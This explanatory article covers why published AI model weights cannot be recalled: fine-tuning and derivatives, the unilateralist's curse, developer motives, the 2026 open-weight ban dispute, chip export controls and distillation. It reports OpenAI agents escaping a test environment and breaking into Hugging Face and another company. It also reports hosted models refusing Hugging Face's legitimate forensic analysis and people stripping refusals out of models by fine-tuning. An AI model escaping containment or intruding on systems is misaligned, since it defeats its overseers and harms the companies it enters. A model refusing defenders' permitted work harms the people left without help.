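# Private releases of powerful AI that cannot be recalled

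## What is released, by whom, and what recall would mean

An irreversible AI release happens when someone releases a powerful AI model, or an agent built on one, and nobody, including the releaser, can take it back. Usually, a company trains a model and publishes the resulting file online for anyone to download. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all done this. A thief or leaker can also publish a model against the developer's wishes. At least in principle, a person can make an irreversible release by starting an AI agent that nobody can stop.

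The inability to recall published models matters more now that their capabilities are closer to those of the best models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the lead of the best unpublished models at less than a year. By October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had reported that its downloadable Kimi K3 trailed the top American models overall but beat two of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

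### Weights, and where they sit

A language model is a very long calculation. The software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. Training software sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly over a huge collection of examples until the output improves. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

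Running a released model takes hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what is needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original two bytes per weight, the cost is about $300,000. Users can avoid buying equipment by renting machines from a cloud company, and some small models run on a personal computer. Still, not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that direct misuse of the largest models is likely to come mostly from well-resourced groups. The cost of hardware gives the developer no control over those who can afford it.

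A hosted model is one whose weights stay on the computers of its developer or a licensed provider. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can watch for misuse, block a customer, add a filter or swap in a different version. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in an interview with CBS News. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he said, and others let you take it home and do what you like with it.

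A developer can publish a model's weights and also sell access to the model through an API, as DeepSeek does with v3. If DeepSeek closed the API, every downloaded copy would still work.

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Most releases leave out the training data and training code, so an outsider cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Meta's Llama models also come with a restrictive licence. The missing data and code hardly matter for recall, because someone who already has the weights does not need to rebuild them.

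### Altered copies, and agents

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves, using far less data and computing power than the original training. A popular, inexpensive method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin blocks, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, and add their product to the original, so that only 320,000 numbers need training. People use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but also to remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Some providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning too, but the altered model stays on the provider's machines.

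A fine-tuned copy is one kind of derivative model, a model made by altering, compressing or merging a published one. Compression includes quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, and pruning, which removes some of the weights. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Taking down the original file does not remove its derivatives, and their number grows quickly. CBS News found that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", slang for models whose refusals have been stripped out.

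Distillation is a separate process with a similar effect. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another until it acquires some of the other's abilities. Since this requires only outputs, it also works on hosted models, without any transfer of the original weights.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A control program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces an instruction, the program executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. The program can run on a rented server while a hosting company runs the model elsewhere, in which case the agent stops working if either goes down. If an agent runs on downloaded weights, no outside supplier can cut it off.

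### Who counts as a non-state actor

"Non-state actor" literally means anyone who is not a government, including companies, university groups and volunteer communities. That sense suits this subject better than the narrower one, because companies publish most of the powerful models. Security writing mostly uses the term for people with bad intentions. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, lists individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection of essays, places private companies, research communities and individual developers where state regulation and non-state use meet.

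People who obtain a published model can release it themselves. Tse and colleagues group potential users by what they can do with a model, from ordinary users who run it unmodified, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources similar to the original developer's. They stress that these groups interact. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user can then download the dangerous version without any skill.

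Governments still have some control over private releases. A company has an address, staff and bank accounts, and its home government can forbid a release or punish one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Those rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In July 2026 both the American and the Chinese governments were weighing new restrictions on open models, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Governments have less leverage over a volunteer group spread over several countries, and almost none over an anonymous leaker until investigators identify the person.

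A government can fine or imprison the person who published a model file and still have no way to reach the copies on other people's hard disks. A licence can also do little once the file is out. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its models, though users in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

### Three routes to the same result

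Bengio and colleagues divide access to AI models into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, only the developer can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a particular app. At the third, they can call it through an API, and at the fourth they can also fine-tune it through an API, as OpenAI has allowed with GPT-5. At the fifth, people can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then with none.

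A developer loses the ability to recall a model when it moves from the fourth level to the fifth. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that up to the fourth level the developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down, but from the fifth level on it can do none of these to copies that others hold. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that step.

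A developer that deliberately releases a model that can't be recalled does so by publishing its weights, and it can approach that step in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights last, according to Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly with Z.AI staff. Staging gives a developer time to find problems before it publishes the weights, while it can still reverse course. A download restricted to approved users is an intermediate case, because the developer knows who has the file but depends on every one of them to keep it safe and delete it on request.

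Theft or a leak can put a model from any of the closed levels beyond recall, without any decision by the developer. The thief may keep the file private, sell it or post it, and only posting it gives the public what an open release would. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported that after break-ins in October 2026, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, confirmed that intruders had reached incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* also mentions partially created models among the exposed material. Incomplete weights may not make a working model, so this is not a known theft of a usable one.

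Leaked access to a model is less serious than leaked weights, because the developer can shut off access, though headlines use the same word for both. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), outsiders got into Mythos in April 2026 by guessing where it was located online. Anthropic, the American company that developed the model, had held it back as too dangerous for general release. By that account, the outsiders could use the model but did not get a copy of its weights.

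The agent route does not fit on the range of access because it involves a running process escaping control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face and, Fortune (2026) confirmed, a second technology company. The episode lasted about a week. OpenAI was running the models itself in an internal test, so it could cut them off once it knew what they were doing. For an escape to be irreversible, the agent would have to run on weights and machines that no responsible party controls or can find.

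### Four ways of taking it back

"Taking a model back" can mean stopping new downloads, deleting existing copies, disabling running copies, or undoing what people have learned or built from the model. These acts differ a good deal in difficulty. Stopping new downloads is withdrawal, which leaves existing copies in use. Recall means ending the use of copies that others already hold, which requires deleting or disabling them.

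| Act | Hosted model | Published model | Running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new supply | Yes, the provider closes access | In part: websites can remove the file, but others can repost it | Yes, if every person able to start another one cooperates |
| Delete existing copies | Yes, while all copies are on the provider's machines | No | Only on machines that someone has located and can control |
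| Disable running copies | Yes | Only where a cooperating company hosts the copy | Yes, if it depends on a hosted model and the provider can identify it; otherwise someone must find the machines |
| Undo what people learned or built | No | No | No |

Withdrawing a model has some value even after it has been published. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing it from Hugging Face or GitHub is a real obstacle for casual users, though a determined person can still find a copy that somebody has saved or reposted.

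Deletion cannot recall a published model because nobody knows where all the copies are. The licence for GLM-5.2, one of Z.AI's published models, requires no registration, so there is no list of holders to start from. Even with a complete list, the developer could only ask people to erase the file and trust that they did.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published and people were downloading more than three million times a month, the company could have issued a corrected version, but only users who chose to install it would have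 benefited. A government can also force a hosted model offline, but it cannot do this with published weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide in June 2026 after a US order.

Many legitimate users want this permanence. Solaiman and colleagues count stable access to an unchanging version among the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware, along with privacy for sensitive data. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on a downloaded model does not have to worry that the supplier will alter or discontinue it. Any mechanism that let a developer disable copies remotely would take that assurance away. It would also have to withstand attempts to remove it by users who have the whole file.

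Providers of hosted models cannot carry out the fourth act either. When a provider switches a model off, its customers keep the software it wrote for them and whatever they learned from its answers, and a rival who has distilled it keeps the distilled model. More remains when the weights have been published, because every derivative remains too. Shutting down an agent also does not return the data it copied or repair the systems it changed.

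## Why one developer's decision is enough

Nobody can recall a published model, so the last chance to prevent a harmful release is before publication. The developer usually decides alone, with no shared standards to guide the decision, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. Several developers may have models of similar ability at the same time, and only one of them has to publish. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that malicious users can then turn to the unrestricted model, whatever limits the other developers have placed on theirs.

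### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined situations in which any one of several people can act without the others' consent in a way that affects everyone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Probably only four governments had known the secret, and all four had kept it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that publication would do more good than harm.

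Good intentions do not prevent a harmful release. Bostrom and colleagues assume a group in which everyone wants the common good and will act only if they think the act does more good than harm. Nobody knows the act's true value, so each person estimates it, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The act happens if any one estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the further that person's estimate is likely to be above the true value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overrated the item.

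Suppose each of N AI developers has a probability p of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent. The probability that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of a release is −1, and the developers' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes by mistake if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that at least one developer publishes is 0.58 with five equally careful developers and 0.82 with ten.

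Having more developers isn't a problem when a release would do good, because if one is too cautious, another will probably publish. The group therefore rarely misses a good release but often makes a bad one, so its errors don't cancel out over many decisions.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to reversible acts, but it is more serious for an open-weight release, which neither the developer nor its more cautious rivals can undo.

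### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who is acting for the common good, and could act alone, should become less willing to do so. They should be just reluctant enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone did the same.

One way to follow the principle is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may settle the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

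A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the release would be worth if every other capable developer had considered publishing and declined. In that case its own estimate is probably too high. To bring the risk in the example back to 0.16, each of the five developers would have to publish only when it estimated a benefit above about 0.8, instead of above zero. This would block few good releases, since one with a true value of +1 would still go ahead more than 98% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also calculated which thresholds give the best average result when the true value is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and found 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

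The remaining approach is for developers to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or customs or by holding a vote. If the five developers took a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for the majority to be wrong, which has a probability of about 0.03. Requiring unanimous consent would be too strict, because the most pessimistic developer could then block a good release.

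Scientists have held back together before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. A similar agreement would be harder to reach among AI developers, who are spread over several countries and compete for customers. National laws can't fully replace such an agreement, because if each country decides separately, the release will come from whichever country views it most favourably.

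Partial agreement leaves much of the risk. If four of the five developers require a benefit of 0.8 before releasing and the fifth follows its own estimate, the probability of a mistaken release is 0.27.

The principle also faces a historical objection. Read strictly, it implies that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, because most colleagues with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. For AI, the historical average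 matters less than the worst case, such as a release that helps someone start a pandemic.

### Shared errors

AI developers' errors are correlated, although the simple formula treats them as independent, because developers run similar tests, read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a source they all share, the probability of a mistaken release falls from 0.58 to 0.41 with five developers, and from 0.82 to 0.54 with ten. If they all made the same error, the probability would stay at 0.16 however many developers there were.

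But shared errors also weaken the remedies. If the standard tests miss a dangerous ability, developers who all rely on those tests will probably miss it too, even if they vote on the release.

### Why companies publish

Companies also seek profit, so a commercial gain from publishing makes the curse worse. Suppose the gain is large enough that each of the five developers will publish unless it estimates the harm at more than 0.5. If their errors are independent, the probability of a mistaken release rises from 0.58 to 0.84.

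Commercial motives can also favour secrecy. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a company that sells access to a hosted model may withhold the weights even when publication would benefit society. Another company may publish too readily to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. These biases don't cancel out, because a company that keeps its own model closed can't stop a rival from publishing.

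*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) collects many of the reasons Chinese developers give for publishing their models. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage. He described open source as more a cultural than a commercial choice, one that earns respect. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that free models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li of Z.ai as saying that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models".

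In March 2024, before Moonshot published its Kimi models, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that companies that were behind were more likely to do it. In August 2025, after Moonshot published Kimi K2, Yang called the decision a mixture of belief and strategy. Publication could bring in customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2, although it didn't improve the underlying model.

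Some commentators think Chinese companies publish their models' weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Moonshot fits this explanation. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, and publishing the weights would let other companies host the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as a general explanation. Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and publishes more models than anyone else there, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep theirs closed.

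If companies publish model weights mainly because they are behind, they may stop when they catch up. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, within about a week (Zhang Yiyi, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, 2026). By November it had unveiled a new flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Politics as well as commerce may explain this, because the Chinese government had proposed export controls in October. The government had never endorsed openness without conditions. Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source also called for AI to remain secure and controllable (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

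American companies are divided too over whether to publish their models. Meta has argued that its published models give businesses more control and lower costs, and acknowledged that it benefits when they are widely adopted. The leading American developers keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors will distil them, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

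### What withholding costs

Withholding a model also takes it away from people who would use it for protection. The example so far has left this out by treating not publishing as safe, with a value of zero. Commey's argument depends on who has another way to get a similar model. A government agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal one, distil one or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains security software often can't. In that case, withholding may delay defenders more than the most capable attackers.

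Commey models the rate, λ, at which each group obtains a substitute. After t years, the probability that a member of the group still has none is e^(−λt), and a release helps only those without one. With illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute after one year. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, publication helps the defenders more. It also greatly helps casual attackers, who have hardly any other way to get such a model.

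Which effect is larger depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, keeping the model hosted in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for hosted access rose to 32.3%, almost level with publishing with safeguards. These percentages reflect the chosen assumptions and don't measure how likely each policy is to be best in reality.

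The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that defenders can need a model they run themselves. The company wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. Hosted models refused because the records contained working attack commands, and their providers' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and says it finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Commey points out that defenders could get the same benefit by running a vetted model themselves, without the developer having to publish it to everyone.

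### When a similar model is already public

A developer may accept all of this and still argue that its release will change little, because people can already download something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. If a new model offers only what people can already get cheaply, its marginal risk is small.

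A release can have a low marginal risk even when the ability already in circulation is dangerous. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, scored about the same. On this test, publishing gpt-oss-120b added little to what a would-be attacker could already get. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

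OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). But a hosted model is a poor baseline because its provider keeps control of it, so a downloadable model that is slightly weaker than GPT-5 may not be as safe.

Even comparing each release with other open models can let risk build up when developers do it repeatedly. Suppose a rule allows each new release to increase risk by up to 10% over the most dangerous model already public. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times as high, though every developer had followed the rule. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small increases could add up in this way until someone released an unacceptably dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations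 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the last a "slippery slope". A fixed limit would avoid this problem because earlier releases would not raise it. Better defences can also offset some of the increase in risk by making society harder to attack.

A comparison made on the day of release can also miss what happens later. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for users who got past its safeguards, and whose safeguards could be weakened by further fine-tuning. They add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

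Some developers argue that if they don't publish, someone else will. This prediction can become self-fulfilling if every developer acts on it. Even when it is correct, waiting has some value. If a rival would publish an equally capable model six months later, withholding gives defenders six months to prepare, though how much this helps depends on whether they use the time.

### The dispute over a ban

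By July 2026, Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed, even though most of their models are closed, and that Anthropic did not.

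The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. In their view, open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. Closed models also carry risks, because someone can break into them and reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure.

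The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". With published weights, that proof would come too late for a recall.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or terrorists. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

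Amodei disagreed with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions, and said that testing would have to be global and include China. This fits the unilateralist's curse, since developers elsewhere would not have to pass a test required in only one country.

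Both sides had money at stake. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed models from competition, a charge Amodei rejected in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and cloud companies that can earn money by hosting open models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defends open models as one useful kind of product among several, arguing that some users want a closed model that is ready to use while others need something cheaper that they can adapt. It accepts that some concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in critical infrastructure are legitimate. But it considers government restrictions the greater danger at present, because they could hold back innovation and give the state more control over access to information. It also cites the Hugging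 Face case, but wrongly names Claude as the attacker instead of OpenAI's agents. Cato's case is strongest for ordinary models, where a bad choice of product is easy to correct, and it does not address what to do about a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt put the added chance of one like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher estimate requires a larger probability or a deadlier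 disease. Greenblatt called the 100,000 figure very uncertain. It is also relative to a world with no such open models and good safeguards on closed ones, so it does not measure how many deaths one more release would add once similar models are public.

Greenblatt still thought the benefits probably outweighed these deaths. Open weights let outside researchers study a model's inner workings and retrain it freely. This could help them prevent a later, larger disaster in which AI systems escape human control. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so reducing it even slightly would save many lives in expectation. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that remains true, developers could keep the most dangerous models closed and lose little of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed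 that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

Greenblatt did not recommend such releases, and called it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to make one on its own authority. Greenblatt thought an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, would be a more acceptable judge. Greenblatt also expected the harms of open weights to outweigh the benefits once models could copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of about 1.5.

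## How a private developer gets the chips, data and model outputs it needs

To build a leading model, a developer needs chips, data, skilled staff and a great deal of money, and other people control much of the supply. If they refuse to provide it, the model may never be built or released.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (The Wire China, 2026) and published the weights on 27 July. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the model, with 2.8 trillion weights, was the largest open-weight model so far. By then the United States had been trying for almost four years to keep the best chips from Chinese developers.

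### Buying, renting and smuggling chips

Chips are the easiest part of the supply to control, because few companies can make them and they are expensive. Nvidia designs the ones that most leading developers want. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the vast majority of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. If eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $200,000, a cluster of 10,000 costs about $250 million, not counting buildings and electricity.

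The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it moved to stop Chinese companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The rules have since both tightened and loosened. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for what amounts to a 25% fee. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the H200 as a significant step up from China's own chips, though not the best that American companies have. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check every shipment, and total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive.

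Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had also been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce the licence requirement on these subsidiaries too, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

A Chinese developer could also rent chips, for example from a data centre in Malaysia. The developer would upload its training software and data over the internet and download the finished weights, so the chips would never enter China. As late as May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such rentals as perfectly legal, even when the data centre was in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that its rules did not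 cover the sale of computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026. They made up a third of the computing in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s' worth. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative. The research group Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of the computing it has found there is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, which makes renting easier to interrupt than its size suggests.

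Smuggling is harder to measure. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites industry insiders who say China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these fall far short of what its developers need for training. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department has since put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so new sales to it need a licence that officials will normally refuse. Tom's Hardware reported that Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres there not to serve the company. Unlike the licence requirement, that could hamper Megaspeed's use of chips it already has.

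### Data, staff and money

Most training data is public text and code, so nobody can easily cut off a developer's access to it. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away an archive of billions of web pages, and a developer that downloads such an archive can reuse it for every later model. The data that costs money is a narrower set, made up of worked solutions to hard problems, expert corrections, and records of agents completing long tasks. Developers can pay people to write this material or get it from a stronger model.

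American export controls do little to restrict staff who already live and work in China. According to the Hindustan Times article, China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy, but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

Investors and banks control the money and respond quickly to legal risk. After the United States tightened its rules in November, bankers began reassessing a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was to supply computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The sanctions American officials threatened in July would also work partly by scaring off lenders and customers. Chinese AI companies have struggled to make a profit, so they can't easily replace outside money with their own.

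### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer use another company's model, the teacher, to produce the expensive part of the training data. The developer writes a large set of prompts covering the abilities it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an API, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. Code is easy to filter because a program can run it and check whether it passes its tests. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

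This last step works one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the teacher answered prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, given everything before it. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. Over millions of answers, the student comes to write as the teacher would, including on prompts that neither has seen before.

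A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it outputs. The provider of a hosted model usually returns only the text, and may also hide the model's intermediate reasoning.

Distillation transfers behavior that appears in the teacher model's answers, such as how to break a problem into steps, when to call a tool and how to check a result. It doesn't transfer the teacher's weights or design, or knowledge that never comes up in the answers. The student model also copies any mistakes that aren't filtered out of those answers. It needs a strong base model to start from, because a small, poorly trained model can imitate the style of an expert proof without being able to construct one. The filters that a provider runs around the teacher are on the provider's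 machines and don't transfer to the student.

Distillation can't replace the rest of training because it yields too little text. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters reported the figure in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, those exchanges would have yielded nearly 200 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion, roughly 75 times as many. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the distilled text would cost about $5 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to train.

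Most of those trillions go into pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Distilled answers are more useful in post-training, the shorter stage that refines how the model does particular tasks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected blocked distillation to slow intermediate releases soon, and restrictions on rented computing to have a major impact on pretraining flagship models.

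### The dispute over Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of relying on both distillation and restricted chips. He wrote on X that the company had built a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

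Buying restricted servers without a licence would break American export rules. Renting time on servers in Thailand is a different legal matter, and the Carnegie Endowment had called this kind of arrangement legal two months earlier. In November BIS said that a 2023 rule had prohibited such arrangements all along, because it barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about this claim and points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing.

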